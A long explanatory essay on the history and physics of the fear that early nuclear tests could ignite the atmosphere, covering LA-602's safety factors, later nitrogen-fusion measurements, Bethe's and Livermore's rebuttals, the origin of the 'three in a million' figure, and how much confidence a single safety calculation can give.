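The loss curve lies above both gain curves throughout. At low temperatures, the gain on the tunnelling curve is negligible compared with the loss. At 1 MeV the safety factor, the loss divided by the gain, is still several hundred. The tunnelling curve then climbs steeply because a growing share of collisions clears the barrier, while the loss rises only slowly. Just beyond 10 MeV, the safety factor falls to about 1.6. With a constant cross section, the gain at 10 MeV is 0.42 × √10, or 1.3 MeV per microsecond for each nucleus, so a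 factor of 1.6 means a loss of about 2.1 MeV per microsecond for each nucleus.

The factor falls because the gain curves climb steeply before they level off. Wiescher and Langanke write that it falls as the curves level off, but levelling off would help, since it keeps the gain from catching up.

The abstract of LA-602 describes this fall in the safety factor to 1.6 as the only disquieting feature of the result. That is a small factor for a question about the survival of life on Earth, but it does not measure how close Trinity came to disaster. It compares a loss that physicists could calculate quite well with a gain that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had inflated at every step, and it applies only at a temperature thousands of times higher than that of a fission bomb. How much confidence such an argument justifies is a separate question.

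The density of the air does not affect the safety factor. In denser air a nucleus meets more nuclei to react with, but an electron also meets more nuclei that deflect it, and both rates rise by the same factor. *Revisiting p-11B Fusion* leaves density out of its comparison for the same reason. By this test, a bomb therefore gets no closer to igniting the air by exploding at high altitude or by compressing the air around it. Density affects only the size of the region the bomb has to heat.

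The official history of Los Alamos gives one figure from the laboratory's early work on the problem, an energy loss 60 times the gain at a temperature of 3 MeV. The formulas in LA-602 cannot give so large a ratio. Even if air at 3 MeV lost energy as fast as it does at 10 MeV, the loss would be only about ten times the tunnelling gain.

The early calculation may have assumed that the electrons were as hot as the nuclei, which would greatly increase the radiation. If so, the official history was describing a separate, cruder calculation, although the date would also fit a draft of LA-602. The more careful calculation would then have made the margin look thinner. This inference rests on only one number, and the two calculations may have differed in some other way, but the mismatch is some evidence that an independent early calculation existed.

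### Could a bomb heat enough air?

The volume of air that a bomb would need to heat depends on how far the fragments travel. An alpha particle from the magnesium reaction starts with about 15 MeV. In ordinary air it would stop within about 20 centimetres, because it would lose energy to slow electrons. In air heated to 10 MeV, the electrons move much faster than the alpha particle and take little energy from it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller estimated that it would travel about 57 metres through this hot air.

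They therefore worked out what it would take to heat a sphere of air 57 metres in radius to 10 MeV:

- The sphere contains about 1,000 tonnes of air, with some 4 × 10³¹ nuclei and 3 × 10³² electrons.
- Each nucleus needs 15 MeV on average, since the average energy of a particle in a hot gas is one and a half times the temperature. The nuclei together need about 6 × 10³² MeV.
- The electrons are much cooler but more numerous, and they bring the total to roughly 8 × 10³² MeV. That equals the energy of about 30,000 million tons of TNT.
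- A kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases between 4 and 5 × 10²⁶ MeV if every nucleus in it splits.

On these figures, a bomb would have to split about 1.5 million kilograms of material and put all the energy into the air. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought that at most 1 per cent of a fission bomb's energy would be available to produce such a temperature. The bomb would then have to split about 150 million kilograms, which as solid uranium would fill a cube 20 metres on each side.

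Wiescher and Langanke use a figure of about 20,000 tons of TNT for the energy released by the Trinity bomb, which means that little more than a kilogram of its plutonium split. The bomb fell short of what was needed to ignite the air by a factor of more than a million if all of its energy had gone into heating the air, and by more than a hundred million if only 1 per cent had. This part of the argument depends on the energy of fission, the number of atoms in a volume of air and the distance a fragment travels, not on any of the assumptions about nitrogen.

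The distance is the weakest of these, so the three men also tried a less favourable case. If the nitrogen turned into oxygen and carbon, the fragments would carry three or four times the charge of an alpha particle and would stop much sooner. A sphere of only 7 metres might then be large enough to hold them. It would contain about 540 times less air and take proportionally less energy to heat. Even with perfect efficiency, Trinity would have fallen short by a factor of nearly 3,000, and at 1 per cent efficiency by a few hundred thousand. But this reaction releases only about three fifths as much energy as the one that makes magnesium, so the safety factor at 10 MeV is correspondingly higher.

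The hydrogen bomb was a bigger worry. Most of a fission bomb's energy turns into radiation inside the bomb, because uranium and plutonium nuclei are highly charged and make electrons radiate strongly. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller pointed out that a hydrogen bomb burning deuterium, whose nuclei have a charge of only one, would keep more of its energy in fast particles, which could heat the nuclei of the air directly. Deuterium also releases about five times as much energy as the same weight of uranium. Even so, the bomb would have had to burn several hundred tonnes of deuterium, and waste none of the energy, to heat the 57-metre sphere.

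They knew of other effects that would make ignition harder, and left them out in keeping with their policy. For example, the comparison of rates does not account for the expansion of hot air. At 10 MeV, fusion would take about ten microseconds to replace the energy in the nuclei, even at the exaggerated rate. But the pressure would drive the air outwards at more than 10,000 kilometres a second, so a ball 57 metres in radius would fly apart in about half that time. The expansion would also cool the air, slowing fusion further.

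### Why a larger fireball does not help

The heating argument leaves a gap because it depends on the size of the bomb, and in 1946 Teller was hoping to build much larger ones. The abstract of LA-602 limits its reassurance to bombs not greatly exceeding "the bombs now under consideration". Wiescher and Langanke quote this limit and take it to mean that a danger remained for more powerful weapons. The next sentence of the abstract, which they do not quote, contradicts that reading. It states that even bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres could not start a chain reaction in air, because of the inverse Compton effect that Bethe had found at Berkeley.

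Radiation from a small patch of hot air escapes directly, but in a larger patch some of it hits other electrons and takes energy from them. At these temperatures, a single collision with an electron can increase the energy of a low-energy photon several-fold. The electrons then draw more heat from the nuclei, and fusion slows.

The importance of this effect depends on how far light travels before it meets an electron. In air at normal density, that distance is about 40 metres, and it is longer for the most energetic quanta. A region big enough to stop alpha particles from escaping is therefore big enough for the extra loss to begin, and the loss increases with the size of the region. A larger bomb would let fewer alpha particles escape but would increase the extra loss.

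Air could not keep itself hot enough to go on burning even in a region so large that the radiation could not escape, as in the middle of a star. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller address this case near the start of LA-602 with Bethe's objection about deuterium, that the trapped radiation would absorb most of the heat. If every nitrogen nucleus in a cubic centimetre of air reacted, the energy would be enough to fill that space with radiation at about 16 million kelvin. That is roughly the temperature at the centre of the sun, but about 7,000 times lower than the temperature at which the safety factor approaches 1.6.

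The calculation treats air as transparent, but its conclusion also holds for real fireballs, which absorb radiation. *Descriptions of Nuclear Explosions* says that a few feet of air absorb the X-rays from a bomb, and Wiescher and Langanke note that the Trinity fireball was opaque and held its heat in. The X-rays from a fission bomb are much less energetic than the radiation from air at 10 MeV, and cold air stops them easily. The absorbed energy stays nearby but spreads through a growing mass of air, which becomes much cooler than the bomb. So the energy either escapes from the hot region or spreads too thinly to cause fusion.

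The remaining case, a reaction that has already started and is spreading, worried people most. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller pictured it as an expanding shell of burning air that grows until any small part of it is nearly flat. Behind the burning front is a layer of hot air that thickens as the front advances. Eventually light can no longer cross this layer without hitting several electrons, and the inverse Compton effect drains heat from the burning air. They estimated that this cooling would become important after the wave had travelled about 100 metres. The atmosphere is many kilometres deep, so the wave would go out long before it ran out of air. They admitted that these numbers might be somewhat wrong, but held that a simple flat wave must go out eventually.

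### What Konopinski, Marvin and Teller left open

The argument about the wave covers only the simplest kind. The last page of LA-602 mentions a "distant possibility" that some less simple mode of burning could sustain itself in the atmosphere. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not describe such a mode, and comparing average rates in evenly heated air could not have ruled it out. Parts of an uneven fire, for instance, might be hotter or hold their heat longer than the average. The limit on trapped radiation would still apply to a very large fire of any shape, but they did not work through the cases in between.

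They also warned that even if the reaction stopped within a few hundred metres, the shock to the ground and the radioactive contamination of the air might be catastrophic "on a world-wide scale". The warning was justified, because all the nitrogen within 200 metres of the bomb would release about as much energy as 450 billion tons of TNT if it reacted. Most retellings leave this caveat out, perhaps because people remember the question of whether the whole atmosphere would burn. The comparison of energy gain and loss also rules out this smaller disaster, since air that loses energy faster than it gains it will not burn for even 200 metres. The argument about the travelling wave does not rule it out, because under that argument the fire could spread about 100 metres before the extra loss becomes important.

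The conclusion at the end of LA-602 is weaker than the abstract. The abstract ends by calling a chain reaction in air impossible. On the last page, the three men wrote only that it was "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, and that unlimited spread was even less likely. They wanted more work on the subject because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Earlier in the report, they had specified that they needed a better measurement of the cross section for two nitrogen nuclei. They had assumed 2 barns because it seemed extravagantly high, but in August 1946 they had no measurement to prove that it was.

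## Did later measurements and calculations bear it out?

Physicists measured the nitrogen reaction in the early 1950s, and the result supported the calculation. The question had already come up in public in the months before Operation Crossroads, the Navy's 1946 tests at Bikini.

### Bridgman's doubt and Bethe's answer

Percy Bridgman had warned that nobody could foresee the results of pushing "far into new territory" with an underwater test. On 15 March 1946 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published Bethe's article "Can Air or Water Be Exploded?". Bethe was answering letters from many scientists and did not name Bridgman, but the article directly addresses his objection.

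Bethe denied that the bomb took nuclear physics into new territory. The nuclei in air or water heated by a bomb move more slowly than those physicists routinely fire at targets. He agreed that new phenomena would appear at higher energies, but for the bomb physicists had to extrapolate to lower ones, where Gamow's theory of tunnelling had agreed with every experiment on light nuclei.

The energies are low because the explosion has to heat the whole bomb, including a firing mechanism, neutron reflector and other inert parts that weigh many times more than the uranium or plutonium. Bethe put the temperature of the surrounding air or water at roughly a million degrees, compared with 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Nuclear reactions around a bomb must therefore be slower than those in stars, which are already very slow. At the sun's centre, hydrogen would take several million years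 to use up the carbon. Bethe wrote that this falls short of an explosion by a factor of at least 10¹⁴. A few million years is about 10¹⁴ seconds, so he was in effect counting any reaction that finished within a second as an explosion, which is a generous definition. He calculated that even if a bomb heated water to 20 million degrees, the most likely reactions would release energy at least 10²⁶ times too slowly to replace the energy lost as radiation.

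Bethe's argument differs from the one in LA-602, which examines whether air could burn at any temperature, including temperatures no bomb could reach. Bethe considered only what existing or planned bombs could do. His margins are therefore enormous, but they depend on the bomb's design. He acknowledged this and wrote that a detailed review would be "absolutely essential" before anyone tested an improved bomb.

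Bethe did not discuss the collision of two nitrogen nuclei, the reaction that most worried Konopinski, Marvin and Teller. At a million degrees the omission hardly matters, because the Coulomb barrier makes that reaction far rarer than the ones he did discuss. He also covered it indirectly by noting that the elements in air and water are common in stars. If any of them reacted readily below 20 million degrees, stars would have used them up or would shine more brightly. He treated this only as supporting evidence, since the temperatures inside stars themselves came from theory. Before the 1950s, some scientists suspected that nitrogen nuclei fused with each other in stars, because one way stars burn hydrogen leaves extra nitrogen behind. According to Wiescher and Langanke, work on lighter nuclei then made clear that this reaction could not be important in stars.

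Bethe had a stake in the question, because he thought the underwater shot was the only planned test that would teach anyone much, and he feared that the Navy might drop it. His article said that there was no danger, but he was slightly more cautious before the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee. Time magazine quoted him as saying there that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely".

At the end of the article he conceded that some scientists might see a remote chance that the theory was wrong, but he said they would all agree that nuclear war was an immeasurably greater danger. He was probably right, but Bridgman had asked what kind of argument could justify even a slight risk of such a catastrophe. The greater danger of nuclear war does not answer that question, because the Navy would not make nuclear war less likely by exploding a bomb under water.

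The Navy went ahead with the Baker shot that July. *Descriptions of Nuclear Explosions* records that it released the energy of about 20,000 tons of TNT in a lagoon about 200 feet deep. The fireball illuminated the water but did not ignite it. Los Alamos had correctly expected a different danger. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government papers, quotes the laboratory's estimate that the plutonium left in the upper water could probably "poison the combined armed forces of the United States".

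### Measuring the nitrogen reaction

The improved bombs that Bethe had in mind soon followed. On 31 January 1950, President Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. That August, a young physicist named Alexander Zucker arrived at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where he worked at Y-12, the plant that had separated the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. A short history published by Y-12 describes his work there.

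Zucker first needed a beam of fast nitrogen nuclei. By November 1950 he and a colleague, Royce Jones, had built a source of nitrogen atoms with three electrons removed. The energy a cyclotron can give a particle rises with the square of its charge, so the same magnet could give these ions nine times the energy of ions missing only one electron. In the spring of 1951 Zucker began building a 63-inch cyclotron inside one of the plant's old uranium-separation magnets, which took about nine months. He and Harry Reynolds then measured the cross section for reactions between two nitrogen nuclei and concluded that it was too small to make atmospheric ignition a credible threat.

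On that timetable, the cyclotron was ready by early 1952. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had asked for this measurement in 1946. The measurement came more than six years after Trinity, but probably before the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test in November 1952.

Accounts differ on whether Zucker knew what the measurement was for. The Y-12 history says that he was given the ignition problem to solve. Wiescher and Langanke write that, by his own account, he and the other experimenters were not directly told why anyone wanted the data. Zucker's own recollection is the better evidence, and he may have guessed or learned the reason later. If he didn't know, the secrecy had one advantage, because he couldn't lean towards the reassuring answer without knowing which one it was.

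In *Nuclear Reactions with Energetic Nitrogen Ions*, Reynolds, Scott and Zucker (1953) described how they bombarded a target with nitrogen ions for up to half an hour, pulled it out through an air lock and put it under a Geiger counter. The ions had energies of up to 30 MeV. When a moving nitrogen nucleus hits one at rest, only half of its energy is available for the reaction, but 15 MeV is still well above the barrier of about 8.5 MeV.

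A Geiger counter used in this way detects only radioactive products. The reactions in LA-602 that release the most energy produce stable isotopes of magnesium, aluminium, oxygen and carbon. Anyone using this method alone would have to infer the total cross section from the reactions that yield radioactive products.

Switkowski, Stokstad and Wieland (1976), in *Measurement of fusion cross sections for 14N + 14N*, avoided this problem by detecting gamma rays. A newly formed nucleus usually sheds excess energy as gamma rays of characteristic energies, so a detector can identify stable products as well as radioactive ones. The physicists used a statistical model to calculate the total cross section from these gamma rays. They tested the method on carbon and oxygen, where it agreed well with earlier measurements made in other ways.

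Later measurements of the nitrogen reaction, from the Coulomb barrier down to about 4.6 MeV, showed no sign of a resonance. Bethe had named an unexpected resonance as the greatest danger in estimates of this kind. The result was not certain in advance, because the reaction between carbon and oxygen, which together contain the same 14 protons and 14 neutrons as two nitrogen nuclei, does show resonance-like structure. A simple model of tunnelling through the barrier reproduced the nitrogen data.

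DeYoung and colleagues (1982) extended the measurements to higher energies, between 7 and 25 MeV. These energies matter more for the worst case in LA-602, because in air at a temperature of 10 MeV more than half of collisions between nitrogen nuclei fall in this range. They found that the fusion cross section levels off at a lower value than they had expected from similar nuclei, and that it fluctuates by only 1 or 2 per cent.

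The measured cross section probably never exceeds 1 barn, about half of what Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed. Halving the cross section halves the heating, so the smallest safety factor rises from 1.6 to about 3, provided that the cross section does not rise again at energies above those measured. The true factor is higher still, because the three had also assumed that every reaction released the energy of its most energetic likely outcome.

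The measurements are less direct evidence about real fireballs. According to Wiescher and Langanke, bombs heat the air to only a few million degrees. At that temperature, the nuclei that fuse have energies of a few hundred thousand electron-volts, less than a tenth of the lowest energy Switkowski and colleagues reached, and the reaction is far too rare to measure. The case against ignition still depends on Gamow's theory at those energies, as it did in 1942, but physicists have now tested the theory on nitrogen itself at higher energies.

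The planners were concerned about oxygen because of tests at sea. Wiescher and Langanke write that the Oak Ridge accelerator also made it possible to measure collisions between two oxygen nuclei, but the Y-12 history mentions only nitrogen beams, some aimed at oxygen.

### Bigger bombs and stray neutrons

Wiescher and Langanke also write that the fear of ignition lasted throughout the testing programme, because larger bombs reduced the estimated margin of safety. Larger bombs reduce the margin in only one of the two arguments in LA-602, the one about how much air a bomb can heat.

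That argument became much weaker in 1961, when the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 million tons of TNT over Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic. The figures in LA-602 imply that a bomb would need the energy of about 55 million tons in the less favourable case of a sphere of air 7 metres in radius, so on paper a single bomb now had nearly enough.

In practice, hardly any of that energy could have heated the air to the required temperature. The sphere holds less than two tonnes of air, while the bomb weighed about 27 tonnes, so Bethe's point about dead weight still applied. But Trinity had fallen short by a factor of nearly 3,000 on the same measure, and this bomb had no such margin. The case against ignition therefore relied more on the comparison between heating and radiation, which does not depend on the size of the bomb and which the Oak Ridge measurements had already strengthened.

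The reaction that LA-602 had left out, in which neutrons from the bomb turn nitrogen into carbon-14, added very little heat even in the largest tests. Each fission releases about 200 MeV and two or three neutrons, at least one of which must split another nucleus if the chain reaction is to continue. That leaves at most two neutrons to make carbon-14, which together would add about 1.2 MeV, less than 1 per cent of the energy of the fission. Wiescher and Langanke point out that cosmic rays have always produced carbon-14 in the atmosphere through the same reaction. The bombs only produced more of it, and scientists now use the peak from the 1960s as a tracer and for dating.

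### What would it take to burn an ocean?

In a 1975 article, the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley called for someone to redo the ignition calculation on a modern computer. The article seems to have prompted *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* (1979), a study by Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California.

Whereas LA-602 followed a particular reaction through a patch of hot air, Weaver and Wood worked out the conditions any nuclear detonation would have to meet to travel an unlimited distance through a flat layer of gas or liquid. They considered two kinds of detonation, one in which the hot matter and its radiation are at similar temperatures, and one in which the matter is much hotter than the radiation. They also allowed for fusion chain reactions, in which a fast fragment from one reaction directly sets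 off another instead of just warming its surroundings. They concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a detonation "under any circumstances".

Weaver and Wood's conditions imply that an ocean could burn if about one in 300 of its hydrogen atoms were deuterium, twenty times the actual share, and if something ignited it with the energy of 20 million megatons of TNT. They called this energy, about 400,000 times that of the Novaya Zemlya bomb, "fantastic".

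Two deuterium nuclei have to meet to react, so the reaction rate rises with the square of the deuterium concentration. At the same temperature, the reaction would be 400 times slower in the real ocean than in the imaginary one, while the water would radiate about as much energy. A larger trigger would not make up for this, because it would only start the reaction, and the fuel would still have to sustain it.

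The 1979 study deals with much of what LA-602 had left open, because Weaver and Wood did not have to guess how the burning might start. They asked only about unlimited spread, so the study does not address the smaller disaster that LA-602 also mentions, a fire that dies out after a few hundred metres. The case against that smaller fire is still that air loses energy faster than fusion can supply it.

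The study also came from insiders, since Wood was a protégé of Teller and Livermore designed nuclear weapons. But Weaver and Wood published it in the physics journal *Physical Review A*, where any physicist could look for mistakes. LA-602 had been secret for most of the period when governments were exploding bombs in the air.

### How much does survival prove?

Governments have since exploded about 500 nuclear bombs in the atmosphere without igniting it, which is the simplest evidence that the physicists were right. But people could not have observed any other outcome, because ignition would have killed everyone.

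The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point about natural disasters in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). They argued that every observer necessarily lives on a planet that has survived, however common planet-destroying events are. Physicists had therefore been wrong to treat the Earth's long survival as evidence that certain events of this kind must be rare. Tegmark and Bostrom got around the the problem by using the ages of planets, but the limit they derived applies only to dangers unrelated to human activity, which excludes bomb tests.

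The astronomer Milan Ćirković gave a simple model of the effect in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). Suppose that a disaster has probability P, and that if it happens, it leaves no observers with probability Q. Among the histories that still contain observers, the share with a disaster in their past is

P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ)

This share is always smaller than P. Dividing P by it gives what Ćirković called the overconfidence parameter, (1 − PQ)/(1 − Q). For example, if P is 10 per cent and Q is 90 per cent, only about 1.1 per cent of surviving histories include the disaster, so survivors who judged by their own past would underestimate the danger about ninefold. If the disaster always kills everyone, as burning the atmosphere would, survivors never find one in their past, whatever P is.

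The model fits disasters that strike by chance, such as asteroid impacts. Atmospheric ignition is different, because the laws of physics determine whether air will burn under given conditions. If a bomb like Trinity were bound to ignite the air, nobody would have been alive on 17 July 1945. People were alive that day, so that possibility is ruled out, and the selection effect does not weaken the inference. The Novaya Zemlya test also ruled out ignition by a bomb of that size and design exploded at that height. Neither test could show that a larger bomb would be safe.

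Survival is much weaker evidence about whether the physicists deserved to be trusted. If scientists on a thousand planets checked such a danger by calculation and half of them made a fatal mistake, people on each of the 500 remaining planets would see a perfect record. Nobody can therefore infer from the Earth's record how often such calculations are wrong.

Even without the selection effect, the record would be weak evidence against a small risk that varied by chance from test to test. With 500 tests and no ignition, the usual statistical rule gives an upper limit of about 0.6 per cent per test at 95 per cent confidence, and few people would accept a risk that large to all life on Earth.

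Better evidence comes from observations that could have revealed a danger without killing the observers. Zucker and Reynolds could have measured an alarmingly large cross section and survived to report it. The tests could also have given a warning if nitrogen had begun to burn and then stopped. Four cubic metres of air contain enough nitrogen to release the energy of about 55,000 tons of TNT, more than twice what the Trinity bomb released. Burning that stopped within a few metres of the bomb would therefore have noticeably raised the measured yield, and the people at the base camp would probably have survived to measure it.

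## How sure were they, and where does "three in a million" come from?

The later measurements supported the physicists' conclusion, but they do not show how confident anyone was in July 1945. Popular accounts often express that confidence as a three-in-a-million chance that the explosion would destroy the Earth. The figure comes from Pearl Buck's 1959 article about Arthur Compton in *The American Weekly* and does not appear in any known wartime paper.

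### What Buck wrote

In the passage that Inside Science reprints, Buck wrote that Compton would not proceed with the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth proved to be "more than approximately three in one million". Buck then wrote that the calculated figure was "slightly less" and that the project continued. People who retell the story often merge Compton's limit with the calculated result.

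She quoted Compton directly about his fears, but attributed the limit to him in her own words. She did not attribute the calculated figure to anyone.

The limit and the result are also suspiciously close. If the limit was only approximate, nobody could have distinguished a result slightly below it from one slightly above. And a real calculation of the risk, had one been possible, would have been unlikely to give a result just under a limit that Compton had chosen beforehand. He may have mentioned only one number, which Buck then used as both the limit and the result.

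The limit is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the article. Buck quoted Compton as preferring "the slavery of the Nazis" to any risk of wiping out mankind. Someone who meant that literally would not have accepted any chance, even three in a million.

Three in a million is often misquoted as one in three million. Horgan made this mistake in 2015, in an addendum to his interview with Bethe, and repeated it in an updated version, *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023). Three in a million is about one in 333,000, so the mistake understates the risk by a factor of nine. Nautilus gives the figure correctly, as a limit.

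Horgan also writes that Compton approved the atomic test after the calculation. Buck wrote only of "the project", and the difference affects which calculation Compton could have had in mind. Compton was responsible for the physics of the bomb in the summer of 1942, but by 1945 Groves and Oppenheimer were in charge of the test. If Compton ever applied such a limit, he probably did so in 1942, when the best calculation was Bethe's. Bethe told Horgan that Compton never saw that calculation.

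### Dudley, Bethe and the *Bulletin*

Buck's figure drew little attention until November 1975, when H. C. Dudley repeated it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Dudley imagined a runaway reaction that would burn the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the sea and melt the planet to its core. He no longer presented the figure as a limit. Bethe quoted him as claiming that the probability had been slightly less than three parts in a million.

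Bethe replied in the *Bulletin* in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. He wrote that there had never been any such probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Dudley conceded some points in a second letter but proposed other ways a reaction might run away, including the fusion of ordinary hydrogen in the ocean. The editor answered that letter himself and closed the correspondence.

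A government official also asked the Livermore weapons laboratory for its opinion, and its director, Roger Batzel, replied on 23 December 1975. His letter, *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (1975), described new computer calculations whose assumptions exaggerated the danger far more than those in LA-602. For the air, his staff assumed a bomb of 375 million tons of TNT, more than seven times as powerful as the Novaya Zemlya bomb. They gave nitrogen a cross section of 1 barn even at energies more than a thousand times too low to clear the Coulomb barrier, and five times the geometric cross section at energies above the barrier. The nitrogen still stopped burning after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the bomb's energy.

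For the sea, they assumed more than a hundred times the real share of deuterium and a bomb of 500 million tons. Fusion in the water added 0.006 per cent. Even a sea of pure heavy water failed to burn. (Weaver and Wood's imaginary ocean, with much less deuterium, could burn only because they allowed it a trigger about 40,000 times more powerful.)

Batzel concluded that ignition was "completely impossible". Like Bethe, he gave no probability. He supported his conclusion with margins, such as how far fusion energy fell short even on absurdly favourable assumptions.

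### Did Compton say it?

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, looked into the figure while studying how physicists had assessed the risks of particle colliders. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation had produced it, but he thought that Compton probably did say it. As far as Kent knew, Compton never corrected Buck's account. A correction would have been easy, and Compton had a strong reason to make one, since the article had him gambling with the future of humanity. Kent inferred that Compton really had regarded three in a million as roughly the largest acceptable risk. (Whether he should have is a separate question.)

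The inference is reasonable but not strong. Kent himself noted that no controversy followed the article, so Compton had less need to defend himself. He also had little time to do so before he died in 1962. Buck's heavy borrowing from Compton's memoir further complicates the inference, although Compton would at least have written the borrowed passages.

In April 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the figure through the physicist Kurt Gottfried. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large". This does not quite agree with his 1976 letter, which said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. If Compton had made the number up, Buck may have reported him accurately. Both explanations were guesses, because Bethe had not been at the interview. He was a much better witness on whether the calculations could have produced such a number, and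 his view on that never changed.

Compton probably did give Buck a figure like this, perhaps to convey how small a risk he would have tolerated. It is much less likely that anyone had calculated it.

### Why LA-602 gives no odds

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller finished LA-602 after the war, so Compton could not have based his decision on it. But it is the fullest surviving version of the argument, and Kent found no estimate of the risk in it, nor any result from which he could derive one.

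The safety factor, about 1.6 at its lowest, compares two rates of energy flow and does not give the probability of ignition. Similarly, an engineer who designs a bridge to carry 1.6 times the heaviest expected load cannot calculate the chance that it will collapse without also knowing how much the loads and the strength of the steel might vary.

To turn the safety factor into odds, the three men would have had to estimate three probabilities: that the true heating rate exceeded even their inflated one by more than 60 per cent, that a bomb would heat enough air to 116 billion kelvin, and that they had overlooked something. They did not try to estimate any of these. They used the worst plausible value for each uncertain quantity instead of assigning probabilities to the possible values, so the odds cannot be calculated from their results.

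Kent distinguishes a risk estimate, which is a judgement of how large the risk is, from a risk bound, which is a ceiling that the risk should not exceed, though the true risk may be zero. Compton's figure, as Buck reported it, was an estimate. LA-602 puts an upper limit on the energy that fusion could add to hot air, but this does not bound the risk either, because the limit is only as reliable as the physics behind it.

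Bethe's remark that ignition was not a matter of probabilities is true of the physical process, since the air does not ignite at random in three of every million explosions. But people can be uncertain about things that involve no chance. The trillionth digit of pi is fixed, yet someone who has not looked it up can only give each possible digit a one-in-ten chance. Likewise, the physicists of 1942 could have had a probability of ignition in mind, even if none of them wrote it down.

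### How confident were the physicists?

Bethe's certainty is the best documented, though mostly through his own statements. When Horgan asked him in 1991 whether he had been "completely certain" at Trinity, Bethe said yes. His worry that morning was the initiator, a small device he had helped design to supply the first neutrons. If it failed, the bomb would fizzle.

Bethe had been less emphatic in early 1946, when he told senators that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported. Ordinary scientific caution before a committee may explain some of the difference. But Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, suspects that Bethe was tired of the subject in later years. In a comment that Horgan printed with his 2023 article, Wellerstein wrote that Bethe was probably playing down both the effort spent on the question and the concerns that remained in 1945.

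The Manhattan District History contains the firmest official verdict. Hawkins and colleagues wrote that "science and common sense" assured that the atmosphere could not be ignited, based on the very well understood electrical repulsion between nuclei. They allowed that a "philosophic possibility" of destroying the Earth remained, because matter can turn into energy, and hoped that the study of exploding stars would shed light on it. So they claimed to have ruled out only the known danger. However, they wrote this after the test had taken place without igniting the atmosphere.

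David Hawkins, who wrote that part of the history, later gave a less comforting account to Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner. He told Ellsberg "firmly" that before Trinity, Hiroshima and Nagasaki the scientists never confirmed by calculation that the chance of ignition was zero. The blog post *When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction* (2018) quotes this account from Ellsberg's book *The Doomsday Machine* and takes it to mean that the scientists gambled with all life on Earth. However, the post misdescribes the danger they feared as neutrons from fission spreading through the air.

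Hawkins's two statements conflict less than they seem to. A calculation can persuade everyone who checks it without showing that the chance is exactly zero, because the calculation might be wrong. Hawkins may also have spoken more carefully to Ellsberg than he wrote in an official history, or Ellsberg may have made Hawkins's remarks sound stronger than they were.

Ellsberg believed that Fermi, too, rejected Bethe's assurance that ignition was impossible. He quoted a second-hand report that Fermi called ignition a miracle and put the chance of a miracle at about ten per cent. Time told a similar story about an unnamed scientist who offered ten-to-one that the bomb would set off the atmosphere. These numbers are far more alarming than Compton's, but they are even less reliable as estimates. Nobody could collect on a bet that the world will end, so the odds a person offers don't show what they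 believe. The remark about miracles sounds like another of Fermi's jokes, and Bethe said that Fermi did not believe in the danger.

Teller's October 1945 letter to Fermi is more useful because he wrote it only three months after the test and compared his confidence before and after. He called the first test riskier, and since the nitrogen in the air had not changed between July and October, he must have meant a risk that came from incomplete knowledge. Bethe's later statement that ignition was "simply impossible" leaves out this kind of risk.

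Teller was sure that the Super could not ignite the air either, partly because its energy would be no more concentrated than a fission bomb's. Less than a year later, LA-602, which he co-wrote, treated a deuterium bomb as possibly more dangerous than a fission bomb. He still thought the air would not burn, but he had changed his mind about one of the reasons.

According to Wellerstein, Teller asked the physicist Gregory Breit in 1951 to redo the calculation from first principles before the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test. Breit's group improved on some of the methods in LA-602 and reached essentially the same conclusion. Wellerstein doubts that Teller expected to find a danger, but thinks the request shows that Teller considered the question worth reopening.

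The physicists who knew the calculations best were probably very confident at Trinity that the air would not ignite, and Bethe may have had no doubts. The evidence does not support putting a percentage on that confidence, and Conant's moment of alarm at the flash is a reason not to assume that everyone in charge shared it. If Compton did say three in a million, the figure mainly shows that one of the project's senior scientists still thought of ignition as a matter of odds in 1959, seventeen years after Bethe had dismissed the possibility.

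## How much confidence can a single calculation give?

When Bethe called ignition "simply impossible", he assumed the calculation was right. A calculation estimates how likely a disaster is, assuming its reasoning is sound. Anyone deciding whether to set off a bomb also needs to know how likely the reasoning is to be flawed, and how likely the disaster would be in that case. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) gave a simple formula for combining these three probabilities. The three, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, were thinking mainly of the safety of particle colliders.

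### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report can give only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. P(not A) is the probability that the argument is unsound, and P(X | not A) is the probability of catastrophe in that case.

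Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader allows only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is flawed, and only a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. Multiplying these gives a one-in-a-million chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens, which is a thousand times the report's own figure. If the disaster did happen, the most likely explanation would therefore be a mistake in the report.

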